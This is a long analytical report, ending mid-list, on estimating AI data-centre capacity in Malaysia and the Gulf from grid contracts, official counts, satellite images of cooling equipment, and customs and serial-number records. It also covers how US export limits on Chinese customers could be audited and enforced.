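A new data centre rarely needs its full power supply at once, because tenants install their servers in stages. But a developer that requests only enough for the first tenants may have to queue again for more. JLL puts the wait for a grid connection at about 24 months in some emerging markets and up to eight years in some established ones. In Malaysia, TNB's fast track can take 12 months, which makes the country a good place to reserve power early.

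Some electricity reservations are speculative. *Data centres consume only about half of declared power capacity* (Choy, 2025) reports that Malaysia's Energy Commission found signs of this when it looked at customers' commitments and actual consumption. A former project manager told The Straits Times that operators reserved electricity for Chinese customers they hoped to win.

In either case, TNB has to plan for the declared peak. If the demand never appears, someone still has to pay for the substations and power lines. Eco-Business' *Data centre boom creates investment risk for Malaysia’s power system* (2026) reports that some operators commit only for short periods, which could make these costs harder to recover.

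Malaysia has therefore made unused power more expensive. The government wants operators to use at least 85% of the demand they declare, and those that fall short in their first four years face a penalty of RM8.50 (about US$2) per kilowatt per month, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*. If the penalty applies to the shortfall below 85%, an operator that declares 100 MW and uses 50 MW would pay for 35 MW, or about RM300,000 (US$72,000) a month, which is a weak deterrent when the building may have cost several hundred million dollars.

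The charge for unused power that the trade minister announced in October 2026 is stricter. An operator that applies for 200 MW but uses 100 MW will have to pay for all 200 MW, or the government will not let it operate, Malaysiakini reports. Investors must also pay to upgrade transmission lines for their projects.

How well the new charge works will depend on its rate. Before the announcement, operators had already increased the share of declared demand they used, from 47% in June 2025 to 58.5% in August 2026. If the charge makes them reserve less, contracted totals could fall without anyone cancelling a building.

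### How the counters get their numbers

Consultancies build their totals site by site. Analysys Mason draws on investors, governments, planning portals, regulators, equipment vendors and local newspapers (Langham, 2026, *Data centre database*). Property firms also follow land sales and leases, which helps them distinguish real projects from those that have only been announced. But they can't see how much electricity a tenant uses, and they may miss sites that companies build for their own use rather than to rent out. They also sell services to developers and investors, so they have some reason to present a market as large and growing. This is more of a concern for their figures on planned projects than for their counts of finished buildings.

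A consultancy's figures may not be comparable over time either. Cushman & Wakefield (2024) refined its method in the first half of 2024 to account for AI and reflect client feedback. Its operational figure for Johor was only 94 MW in 2023, so a little of the growth in that figure since then may come from the new method.

TNB has meters and contracts, so its figures for actual load are the most reliable of these counts, but they don't separate servers from cooling and they miss electricity that operators generate themselves. Its demand forecasts need more caution, because forecasts of high demand help justify higher grid spending. TNB plans RM13 billion of regulated investment in 2026, and analysts cited in The Star's *TNB demand surges on data centre expansion* (2026) expect it to benefit from higher grid spending.

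Ministries count the projects they approve. The Malaysian trade ministry's figure of 23,500 MW is the maximum demand of approved projects "upon completion", according to HeadTopics' *Malaysia Imposes Strict Environmental Conditions on 117 Approved Data Centres*. A ministry that wants to show it has attracted investment has little reason to remove stalled projects from its list.

Even the Malaysian government's own counts of projects differ. Business Today's *Malaysia Records 143 Data Centre Projects Since 2021 Valued At RM144 Billion* (2025) gives 143, more than the trade ministry's 117 a year later. The earlier count may have treated expansions as separate projects. The Digital Ministry counted 27 in July 2026, only one of them operational, according to *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026). That count includes only projects approved by the government's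 Data Centre Task Force.

Investment banks such as Kenanga mostly rework these figures for investors in utilities and construction companies. A bank's total adds little independent evidence if it comes from the same TNB contracts.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

Knight Frank's 2024 pipeline for Johor was a good predictor of new capacity. It listed 899 MW of future supply beyond the 397 MW already operating. By mid-2026 Johor had 1,110 MW, so developers had added 713 MW, equal to 79% of the pipeline. The share of the pipeline actually completed is probably lower, because some of the new capacity may come from projects announced later.

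The current pipeline is unlikely to do as well. In 2024 the pipeline was a little over twice Johor's operational capacity, but Knight Frank's latest figure is almost eight times as large. Plans have also outpaced construction across Asia Pacific. Retalk Asia (2024) reported 4.2 GW under construction and 12 GW planned in the region in mid-2024. Two years later, Cushman & Wakefield (2026) counted 4.8 GW under construction and 21.7 GW planned.

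Official forecasts of electricity demand have been much less accurate. A chart in an energy ministry presentation by Abd. Latif (2025) appears to forecast 5 GW of data centre demand in Peninsular Malaysia for 2025. Data centres actually used 710 MW, according to CNA's *Peninsular Malaysia power use seen up 4.9% in 2027* (2026), or 850 MW, according to S&P. Even the higher figure is only about a sixth of the forecast. The ministry may have based its forecast on contracts, which already totalled 5.9 GW.

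Its longer forecasts have both risen and fallen. Media Selangor's *Data centres to need 20.9GW of power by 2040* (2024) gives a projection of 7.7 GW for 2030, while the 2025 presentation gives 12.9 GW. Malaysiakini's *Memanfaatkan limpahan ekonomi dari pusat data* (2026), an opinion article, gives 8.39 GW, almost the same as the 8.3 GW already in TNB's contracts in March 2026.

In October 2026 the Malaysian government still projected 20.9 GW for data centres by 2040. Seven weeks later the energy ministry expected data centres to account for 21% of a national demand of 49.8 GW in 2050, according to The Straits Times' *Data centres to double Malaysian electricity demand by 2050*. That is about 10.5 GW, half the earlier projection, even though the target year is ten years later. The Energy Commission had been reviewing its projections because data centres were using less power than they had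 reserved, according to Malaysiakini's *Govt mulls requiring data centres to manage own water supply*.

### Rules for reading a headline figure

- Look for the operational figure first. If an article gives only a "capacity" or "pipeline" total, assume that much of it is unbuilt.
- Divide the pipeline by the recent pace of construction. At the pace of early 2026, Johor would need about seven years to build Cushman & Wakefield's pipeline and 20 years to build Knight Frank's.
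- If the kind of power is missing, treat a consultancy's figure as IT power and a utility's as facility power. In a hot country, multiply IT power by about 1.4 before comparing them.
- Compare contracted power with metered use. In March 2026, data centres were drawing less than a quarter of the maximum in TNB's contracts with operational sites.
- Check the date of the count as well as the date of the article. Johor's operational capacity grew by 24% in six months.
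- Don't add totals from different sources, or add a campus's first phase to a total that already includes it.
- Treat opening dates as optimistic. JLL estimates that 57% of projects worldwide ran at least three months late in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026).

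## How can the capacity of one site be estimated from outside?

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI counts this equipment and uses the count to estimate the site's IT power. It expects 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 200 MW probably has between 140 and 280 MW. That is accurate enough to distinguish a working campus from one that has mostly only been announced. Estimates of the chips inside need more assumptions, and images show almost nothing about who uses the chips.

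### Which sites Epoch AI covers

Epoch AI opened its database in November 2025 with 13 American sites. By the end of November 2026, the database covered 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Epoch AI counts buildings as one site if they run AI chips, share a hardware owner or an operator, and are generally less than 10 km apart.

Epoch AI excludes sites that became operational before 2024, with some exceptions. It includes a planned site only if construction has started and Epoch AI sees a significant chance of completion. This rules out much of the capacity in the pipeline totals for Johor and Brazil.

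On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the sites it covers held 45% of the AI computing capacity deployed worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The range is wide partly because the calculation depends on a separate Epoch AI estimate of how many AI chips have been sold. Coverage is probably lower outside the United States, although Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad to balance the list. Only three of the 86 sites it covered in September were Chinese, according to Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a chart of Epoch AI's data.

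Epoch AI covers at least three sites in the countries discussed here: DayOne's Nusajaya and Kempas campuses in Johor, and Stargate UAE. There may be others, because its overview page doesn't break down the 99 sites by country. Nusajaya has dropped out of the top five by IT power because Epoch AI now lists Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio at 676 MW.

### Finding a site and dating its construction

Epoch AI learns of most sites from news reports, company announcements, other databases and social media. Sometimes it has only a rough location and has to search satellite images to find the exact site. After the New York Times reported Amazon data centres in Mississippi, for example, Epoch AI's researchers found a large area of freshly cleared land in Madison County. They then matched the buildings to those at an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana.

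From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse. To tell them apart, Epoch AI looks for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. A large building surrounded only by trucks and loading areas is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study funded by an AI governance fellowship. Its author also worked on Epoch AI's database, so the two sources are not fully independent.

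The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free, frequent images with pixels 10 metres wide, which show when builders clear land and put up a roof. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with pixels of 30 cm or less, and a recent image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

A series of dated images can also be used to check a company's claims about its progress. The Federation did this for a 100 MW data centre that Khazna, the builder of Stargate UAE, is constructing in the emirate of Ajman. Khazna said on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed earth and the outline of the site. On 21 April 2025, Khazna said the steel structures were complete. But an image from 3 April shows that part of the foundation had not been laid, and the steel was still nearing completion in August.

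The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the change in schedule is harder to explain away. In October 2024 Khazna promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. Six months later it gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

Epoch AI used construction progress in Ajman to forecast when Stargate UAE would open. According to its *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi looked three to six months behind the one in Ajman in November 2025 but were going up faster. Epoch AI therefore expects both projects to be ready in December 2026, with 200 MW of IT power at Stargate UAE. The forecast is weak because the latest high-resolution image of the campus was a year old and Epoch AI does not know how the buildings are cooled.

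On 23 November 2026 Epoch AI still listed the site as under construction, with an estimated opening date of 1 December. The database may therefore now count the 200 MW as operational even without a new image. Anyone using the entry as evidence that the campus is running should check the date of the latest image.

### Permits, generators and substations

In the United States, permits are often the best source on what a developer plans to build. Diesel generators pollute the air, so data centres normally need an air quality permit, which lists the number of generators and how much power each provides. Applications often also include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name.

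Developers often install enough backup generators to carry a site's full load, so the generators' total capacity is a rough guide to the facility's power. This method is less reliable than it used to be, because many of the largest AI sites have far less backup capacity than they would need to meet peak demand.

Substations can also indicate a site's capacity. At xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility had published the capacity of one substation as 150 MW. A newer substation looked about the same size, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW, and the utility's plans confirmed this. The result is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the estimate depended on the utility having published the first substation's capacity. A substation may also serve other buildings nearby.

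Images can show whether a company complies with its permits. Aerial photographs from early 2025 showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, where xAI had permission for 15, according to the Federation. By October, 12 were visible.

### From cooling units to megawatts

If nobody has disclosed a site's power, Epoch AI estimates it from the cooling equipment. It first identifies the type of unit, then measures features such as the number and diameter of the fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products converts these into cooling capacity. Two formulas do the rest:

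- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead
- Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead is needed because the cooling units must also remove heat from power supplies and lighting. This overhead is always between 1 and the peak PUE.

Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, is an example of the first step. One building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit lists their capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute, which is about 212 MW by the industry's standard conversion and within 1% of the model's estimate.

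Epoch AI usually uses a peak PUE of 1.2 for Google. On that basis, the overhead must be between 1 and 1.2, so the building's IT power would be 175–210 MW and its facility power 210–253 MW.

Omaha is one of two sites where Epoch AI could compare its model with the true cooling capacity, and the model matched almost perfectly at both. At other sites it compared the model with a less certain figure, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, and the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that figure. Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data, so this range probably understates the model's error, and the factor of 1.4 is a safer guide.

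Errors could be larger still, since product specifications suggest that the same unit can remove between half and twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Misidentifying the type of unit is worse. Epoch AI once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size.

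A site can also have more cooling than its chips need. In Melbourne, the Australian company Firmus had 53 rooftop chillers by May 2026, according to a copy of Epoch AI's dataset published by Globaïa. That was more than enough for the 18,400 chips Firmus had announced, so Epoch AI based its capacity figure of 41 MW on the number of chips instead.

Using several kinds of evidence is the best protection against such errors. For OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

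### From megawatts to chips and cost

When the number of chips is known, Epoch AI prefers to estimate power from that number, because the result is more reliable than an estimate based on cooling. It multiplies the number of chips by the server power per chip, then by 1.14 to account for the switches and storage.

Usually the number of chips is unknown, and the calculation has to run the other way:

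- Number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × 1.14)

The server overhead covers the other parts inside a server, such as ordinary processors and memory. Epoch AI then converts the number of chips into H100-equivalents.

The analyst must first decide which chips the site contains. Epoch AI infers this from the chips that the owner had probably bought three months before the building opened. For a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI assumes Nvidia B200s. The inference is much weaker if the owner is unknown, as at DayOne Nusajaya.

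Epoch AI estimates cost at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, with $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. It applies the same rate everywhere, although wages, taxes and chip prices vary by location. On this basis, Stargate UAE's planned 1 GW would cost $37.9 billion, about a quarter more than the $30 billion the press has reported.

### A worked estimate for Johor

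DayOne Nusajaya is the best example outside the United States because Epoch AI gives separate figures for each stage of its construction. Epoch AI's entry doesn't state how many cooling units the campus has, but readers can check the later steps of the estimate.

| Operational by | Buildings | IT power | H100-equivalents | Cost | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 1–2 | 50 MW | 34,000 | $1.9 billion | DayOne's website |
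| January 2026 | 1–6 | 240 MW | 282,000 | $9.1 billion | Buildings looked complete |
| October 2026 | 1–10 | 473 MW | 584,000 | $17.9 billion | Their state in April, plus six months |

DayOne's statements provide a check on Epoch AI's figure of 240 MW for buildings 1–6. DayOne reported 120 MW in operation across Johor in 2024, of which 50 MW was in buildings 1 and 2. The other 70 MW must have been at Kempas or in older buildings that Epoch AI leaves out. In January 2026, DayOne reported 390 MW in Johor. If the older 70 MW was still running, buildings 1–6 had at most 320 MW. Epoch AI's figure is 80 MW below that limit, which leaves room for newer capacity at Kempas.

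The next step is to convert power into chips. The first two buildings have 50 MW for 34,000 H100s, or about 1.5 kW per chip, roughly twice what the chip alone draws. The other eight buildings have 423 MW for 550,000 H100-equivalents, which is about 218,000 of Nvidia's newer B300s at 1.9 kW per chip.

This power per chip may be slightly too low. For a site in Dalton, Georgia, Epoch AI lists 12,750 B300s and 28 MW, or 2.2 kW per chip. With the Dalton figure, Nusajaya would hold about 520,000 H100-equivalents in total, 11% fewer than Epoch AI's estimate.

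Multiplying 473 MW by $38 million per megawatt gives a cost of about $18 billion, of which some $12 billion would be for servers and networks. This figure comes entirely from the power estimate, so it adds no independent evidence about the site.

Applying the factor of 1.4 to the whole campus gives a range of about 340 to 660 MW. The least certain part is the 233 MW in the last four buildings, whose opening date Epoch AI inferred.

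Even so, the estimate is more useful than a directory entry. In June 2026, Baxtel's *Malaysia Data Center Market* listed 226.5 MW of operational capacity for DayOne in the whole country, well below what DayOne had reported for Johor alone five months earlier.

### What is harder outside the United States

Governments elsewhere often publish fewer permits, so analysts know less about what a developer will build next. Once construction starts, images can provide some of the missing information.

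Power equipment can also be harder to see in hot, dry countries such as the UAE, where substations may be indoors to control their temperature, according to the Federation. In rainy places such as Johor, clouds can hide a site from ordinary satellites for long periods.

A hot climate affects estimates of a site's IT power. Fortune notes that Malaysian data centres need far more energy for cooling than those in colder countries. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* estimates that a site with closed-loop cooling in the hot climate of Texas will need about 2 GW of facility power for 1.4 GW of planned IT power, a peak PUE of about 1.4. An air-cooled chiller also removes less heat in hotter air, so a model based on standard specifications could overestimate the IT power of a site in Abu Dhabi.

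Colocation makes it difficult to tell AI computing from ordinary computing. A source close to DayOne says TikTok has filled part of Nusajaya's newer buildings with ordinary processors. If so, the estimate of AI chips could be far too high even if the estimate of megawatts is right.

American sites can have the same problem. xAI rents part of a building in Atlanta, and Epoch AI could not tell which cooling units served xAI's part. Epoch AI instead used local development documents, which listed 11,000 H100s and about 1,450 older chips. Few colocation tenants in Johor have disclosed anything comparable.

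The method doesn't work on some buildings. Amazon's standard data centre design has no obvious fans outside, yet one such data centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. That could matter in the Gulf, where Amazon has several data centres and plans more.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

China is a good test of how much analysts can learn about a site without American-style permit records. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses seven high-resolution images, company disclosures and a few local reports to estimate that a campus in Inner Mongolia had 170 MW of operational IT power in August 2026.

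Builders began clearing three zones there in October 2023. Only two later got enough cooling equipment for AI chips, which gave Epoch AI a physical reason to treat just part of the campus as AI capacity. Comparing cooling equipment across buildings could also help at mixed campuses in Johor, but only if each building has its own cooling.

Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings were running. Coloured streaks on a cooling fan indicate that it was turning when the satellite took the picture. In March 2026, water vapour was visible over some of Building 1's cooling towers but not over Building 4, which still had a crane above it. By May, Building 4's fans were turning and cars were parked outside, so Epoch AI counted it as operational.

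These signs show that equipment is on, but not how hard it is working. They also depend on the weather. At an Alibaba site in northern China, Epoch AI inferred that some chillers were idle from what looked like snow in their fan openings. Analysts can't use that clue in Johor, where it doesn't snow.

Official documents still helped to forecast when Building 2 at Horinger would open. A local government announced in September 2026 that the building had passed a step towards completion. Epoch AI allowed three more months for installing servers and forecast an opening in December.

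The number of chips is less certain than the power. Epoch AI estimates 81,000 H100-equivalents, assuming the campus uses two models of Huawei's Ascend chips. It also reduces each building's capacity to 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the whole district. If Huawei's halls were full, the estimate would be about a third higher.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page summarises a study from 6 November that estimated Horinger's computing power at 7% of that of Colossus 2, the largest AI site in the world. Epoch AI has since raised its figure for Colossus 2, which lowers the share to about 5.5%. Even a fairly large error in the estimate for Horinger would still leave it smaller than Colossus 2.

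The method should work about as well in Malaysia or the Gulf if someone pays for enough images. Nusajaya's entry is based on two high-resolution images and Stargate UAE's on one.

### Thermal and radar images

A thermal camera records heat, so it could show whether a finished building is in use. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones for this purpose. In March 2026, SatVu launched HotSat-2, a thermal satellite whose images have pixels as small as 3.5 metres. The Federation expects that to be detailed enough to show useful features, such as a warm roof or the waste heat from chillers.

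Estimating megawatts from such an image would be much harder than seeing that a site is running. The sun also heats roofs, especially in the Gulf, and a single image captures only one moment. Radar could help in Johor because it works through cloud and at night, but it detects shapes and surfaces rather than heat, so it would mainly be useful for tracking construction.

The Federation does not test thermal or radar imaging and leaves both to future research. Epoch AI's published error figures are for its cooling model. Claims that thermal or radar images can measure a data centre's power therefore need stronger evidence than claims for counting cooling units.

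### Paid trackers and public registers

SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also uses satellite images to track data centres, and sells its model to companies for uses such as forecasting. It may well have better information than Epoch AI on some sites, but outsiders can't check because the model isn't public. Epoch AI's method is public, so anyone can examine it and dispute a number.

Commercial directories cover more sites in less depth. Data Center Map's *About our Data* reports 13,525 listings, of which 37% include a figure for power and 7% a PUE. The company has hidden the exact locations of sites in parts of the Middle East from the public because of the current conflict. Its *Stargate UAE* entry lists the first building as under construction and gives no capacity.

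Other trackers cover a single country. Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* describes one for the United States. To build it, Cleanview has to identify developers that use holding companies to conceal their involvement, as Meta did under the name Wildcat LLC.

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues compiled a register of more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025, according to Epoch AI, which maintains it as its GPU Clusters database. The register relies mainly on company statements and press reports. It includes only clusters that have chips suited to AI and high performance compared with other clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page.

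The register covers 10–20% of the world's GPU cluster performance, according to Tech Jacks Solutions, a secondary source that attributes the figure to Epoch AI. The figure for the satellite-based database is 45%, but the two percentages may not measure quite the same thing. The register is better for studying trends over several years because it goes back to 2019 and includes smaller systems. It is a poor way to find out how much of a campus in Johor is running, because companies have little reason to announce delays.

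### What images cannot show

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who also led the work on the register, argued that satellite images were of limited use for tracking computing power because it is difficult to tell from a picture how many chips a site has, what type they are and how much power they use. The Federation accepts that images can't show the inside of a building, but argues that they can still verify construction and give a rough estimate of capacity.

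Epoch AI's later results support the Federation's view on power, but the objection about chips still holds. A photograph taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks a hall will have, but not whether the racks will hold B300s, older chips or ordinary processors. One site can therefore have several times the computing power of another with the same cooling. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt and Nusajaya about 1,230.

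Images also can't show whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions, or whether the buildings on a campus work together as one system. Epoch AI counts neighbouring buildings as one site even if no network connects them.

Not knowing who uses a site's computing power is the most serious gap for US export controls. The November 2026 rule lets a data centre rent Chinese companies only about 1.1 MW of H100s without a licence, but the estimate for Nusajaya could be off by more than 100 MW in either direction. Even a perfect count of the cooling units could not show whether the operator was breaking the rule, so enforcement has to rely on records of chips and customers.

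## How can the chips and their users be tracked?

The US limit on serving Chinese customers works out to about 1 MW of H100s, which is far too little to show up in an estimate of a large site's power. Investigators therefore need records of the chips and their users. Customs offices, host governments, suppliers and cloud companies each hold some of these records, mostly in confidence. Usually only the company that rents out the chips knows who its customers are, and even it may not know whom those customers serve.

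### What customs data show

Customs offices classify goods with codes whose first six digits are the same almost everywhere. Heading 8471 covers computers, including processing units (8471.50) and machines "presented in the form of systems" (8471.49), as quoted in *The potential impact of fiscal rule changes on digital products trade* (2026). Heading 8473 covers parts. Nvidia puts its AI servers under 8471.50 and its separate accelerators under 8473.30, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. None of these codes separates AI hardware from ordinary hardware.

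Taiwan builds many of the world's AI servers, and its trade administration publishes exports by destination. The public data go down only to the four-digit tariff heading, which includes both budget notebooks and AI servers (TrendForce, 2025). Even so, exports to Malaysia grew far too much for notebooks to account for the increase. Taiwan sent Malaysia computers worth $3.4 million in March 2023, $402 million in March 2024 and $1.87 billion in March 2025. Exports reached $2.74 billion in April 2025, bringing the total for the first four months of the year to $6.45 billion, according to SemiMedia's *Malaysia becomes critical node in global AI GPU supply chain* (2025). SemiMedia describes all these exports as GPUs, but the figures probably cover the whole heading.

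Epoch AI estimates that servers and networks cost $26 million per megawatt. At that price, $6.45 billion of hardware over four months would fill about 250 MW of AI data halls. Johor opened roughly 500 MW in 2025, or about 170 MW every four months, and not all of it was for AI. Malaysia therefore seems to have received more hardware than its new data halls could use at the time.

Smuggling is one possible explanation. Lennart Heim, who drew attention to the March figures, suggested they might instead reflect stockpiling before the AI Diffusion Rule's deadline of 15 May 2025, or processing in Malaysia before shipment elsewhere.

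More recent figures are less specific. Taiwan's exports to the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN reached a record $18.9 billion in September 2026, up 93.4% from a year earlier, according to The Standard's *Taiwan says exports hit record in September on AI demand* (2026). That total covers all goods and ten other countries besides Malaysia, so it doesn't show how many AI servers reached Johor.

### Re-exports and double counting

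Malaysia also assembles servers. The Taiwanese manufacturer Wiwynn has built racks in Johor since 2023, and Super Micro's newer plant there can ship up to 5,000 racks a month, according to TrendForce. Even at 10 kW each, 5,000 racks a month would need 50 MW of new data-centre capacity a month. Johor added only about 35 MW a month in the first half of 2026, so a plant running near full output must export much of what it makes.

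It is easy to count the same chips twice when adding up countries' imports. Suppose a set of boards worth $3 million goes from Taiwan to Johor, where a factory builds it into a rack and sells it to a Thai data centre for $3.5 million. Adding Malaysian and Thai imports gives $6.5 million for one rack, and Malaysia seems to have gained computing power that is actually in Thailand.

Subtracting re-exports removes only part of the error, because statisticians normally count goods as re-exports only if they leave more or less unchanged. A rack assembled in Johor would probably count as a Malaysian product. In December 2025 domestic exports made up 75% of Malaysia's total exports, according to the Department of Statistics Malaysia's *Malaysia's External Trade Performance, December 2025*, which leaves a quarter for re-exports. A better method is to subtract all of Malaysia's exports under headings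 8471 and 8473 from its imports under the same headings, though the result would still include laptops.

Smugglers also lie about what they are shipping. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian customs officers found 30 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The paperwork described them as electric components, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). It was the fifth such seizure of the year, and VietnamPlus' *Malaysia foils major AI chip smuggling attempt* puts their combined value at more than $24 million. That is tiny compared with the billions of dollars in monthly trade, but seizures are weak evidence of how much gets through.

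### Shipping records and serial numbers

Trade-data companies sell shipping records that, unlike official statistics, name the buyer and seller. Reuters used records from one such company, ImportGenius, to show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary had imported Nvidia hardware from suppliers including a unit of the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte. Such records are good evidence of a delivery, but not of what happened to the chips afterwards.

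Serial numbers can help trace chips. In November 2026 Bloomberg found the serial numbers of Nvidia Blackwell chips in Chinese documents and reported that a Gigabyte system with 72 of the chips was in a Shanghai data centre. Gigabyte then matched the numbers to a shipment it had made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the system had reached Shanghai.

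This serial-number match is stronger evidence of diversion than any trade total because it connects particular chips to a particular buyer. But it was possible only because someone had already found the chips in China. The manufacturer keeps the list of serial numbers, and there is no public register where a journalist or a Malaysian official could look one up.

### What Malaysia wants operators to report

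Malaysia's planned disclosure law would make applicants report a data centre's operator, location, electricity use and imports of controlled GPUs, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the plan on 12 November 2026. Because the GPU requirement would cover controlled imports, an applicant could fill a site with Huawei chips and report no GPUs.

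The electricity and GPU figures would be more useful if compared. At about 2 kW per chip, 10,000 B300s need roughly 20 MW of IT power. If a site had imported that many but was drawing only 5 MW, most of the chips would have to be idle, uninstalled or no longer on site. The check is less reliable at sites that also run ordinary processors, which could account for the electricity.

Malaysia will probably not have the legal power to collect all this for some time. The Digital Ministry expects to present a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill to Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. It is unclear whether Johari's disclosure duty will be in that bill or a separate law. The US deadline for existing data centres with Chinese customers, 17 February 2027, may well pass before either becomes law. Johari has promised to inform all 117 approved projects of the American requirements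 once Washington officially communicates them, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). The ministry could use its list of these projects to start a register.

The bigger weakness is that the plan is meant to stop smuggling. Johari wants to make sure that controlled chips stay in Malaysia for domestic use. Counting imported chips can help with that, but it doesn't show who rents them. When reporters asked about Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, he said he could not see which law would apply if a company had bought GPUs for its own data centres.

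The ministry intends to collect information about customers "on an ongoing basis", according to The Straits Times, but has not yet received details of those based in China. The usefulness of this information depends on whether operators must name the final users or only the companies that pay them. Royce Tan of MBSB Research wants a secure channel that lets officials identify affected sites without exposing commercial secrets.

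### What Washington can see

The monthly reports on American recipients in the five newly controlled countries will give BIS a record of deliveries that includes each product's stock code (The National Law Review, 2026). For other recipients, BIS has licence applications and export filings. The US government does not publish export filings, for commercial and security reasons.

These records show the total shipped over time, but not what is at a site today. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes making operators keep inventories. BIS already required this of data centres it had approved in advance under a special programme, and those data centres also had to report twice a year. The November 2026 rule abolished that programme, so BIS lost one of its few routine sources of inventory data just as it began to need more of them.

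The new rule relies heavily on customer checks, which normally collect a company's name, address, date of incorporation and accounts. In high-risk cases, Avellar and Grunewald want suppliers to also find out who ultimately owns the company, how much each owner holds, who the directors are and the address where the chips will run. Software can then compare the names with US blacklists and corporate registers.

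This should catch a careless buyer, but a well-organised one can set up a company with a clean record, and the software will miss the connection between the two if its corporate data are incomplete or out of date. The check also takes place before the sale, so it won't cover customers who may arrive a year later.

### Why the landlord knows so little

Colocation makes customer checks harder. Suppose a landlord in Johor leases a hall to a Singaporean cloud company, which rents chips to a software firm in Hong Kong, which trains models for a company in Shanghai. The landlord knows its tenant's name and how much electricity the hall uses. It normally has no access to the tenant's servers or customer accounts. The cloud company knows which account used which chips, but may not know that the Hong Kong firm is working for a company in Shanghai.

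The cloud company's allocation logs and bills are therefore the most useful records for enforcing the limit on remote access. Avellar and Grunewald propose audits that use them to calculate how much computing each customer received:

- Computation = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

Their paper came out before the November 2026 rule and treats limits on cloud access as a future possibility. The rule limits the computing power that a customer can use at one time, so an audit has to record each customer's peak allocation as well as their monthly total. For example, 3,000 H100s rented for one week and 700 rented for 30 days provide the same total computation at equal utilisation, so monthly totals would not distinguish the two customers. The smaller cluster is within the limit of 757 H100s, while the larger one is about four times the limit.

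Customers can also spread their work across several providers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, 7,000 chips in total, and might break no rule as long as the sites don't share work. No operator could see the total from its own records. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud companies share warning signs with one another, as banks do to detect fraud. No such system exists, and cloud companies may be reluctant to share information with competitors.

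### Checking that the chips are still there

An inspector can visit a site and compare the chips' serial numbers with the supplier's list. Checking a random sample from the list is enough. If a tenth of the chips were missing, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them 96% of the time. If one in a hundred were missing, the inspector would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance of finding a missing one.

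Inspectors also have to check that the equipment is real. According to the US indictment in the Super Micro case, the defendants filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied labels and serial numbers after the real servers had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Inspectors should therefore switch the machines on as well as check the labels.

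Avellar and Grunewald rate site visits as highly effective but too expensive for routine use, given BIS's small budget. Video inspections cost less, but an operator could fake the footage, possibly with AI. They also discuss having BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24–48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy. They suggest starting with a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

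The burden on operators might be tolerable. In a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, operators already replaced about 0.45% of the chips each year because of faults. But in Nvidia's densest systems, 72 GPUs work together in a rack, so removing a GPU is more disruptive than taking a card out of an ordinary server.

### How a chip can show where it is

Network delay offers a cheaper check, because no signal can travel faster than light:

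1. Each chip holds a secret cryptographic key that identifies it.
2. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip an unpredictable message.
3. The chip signs the message with its key and returns it.
4. The server measures the round trip and calculates the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

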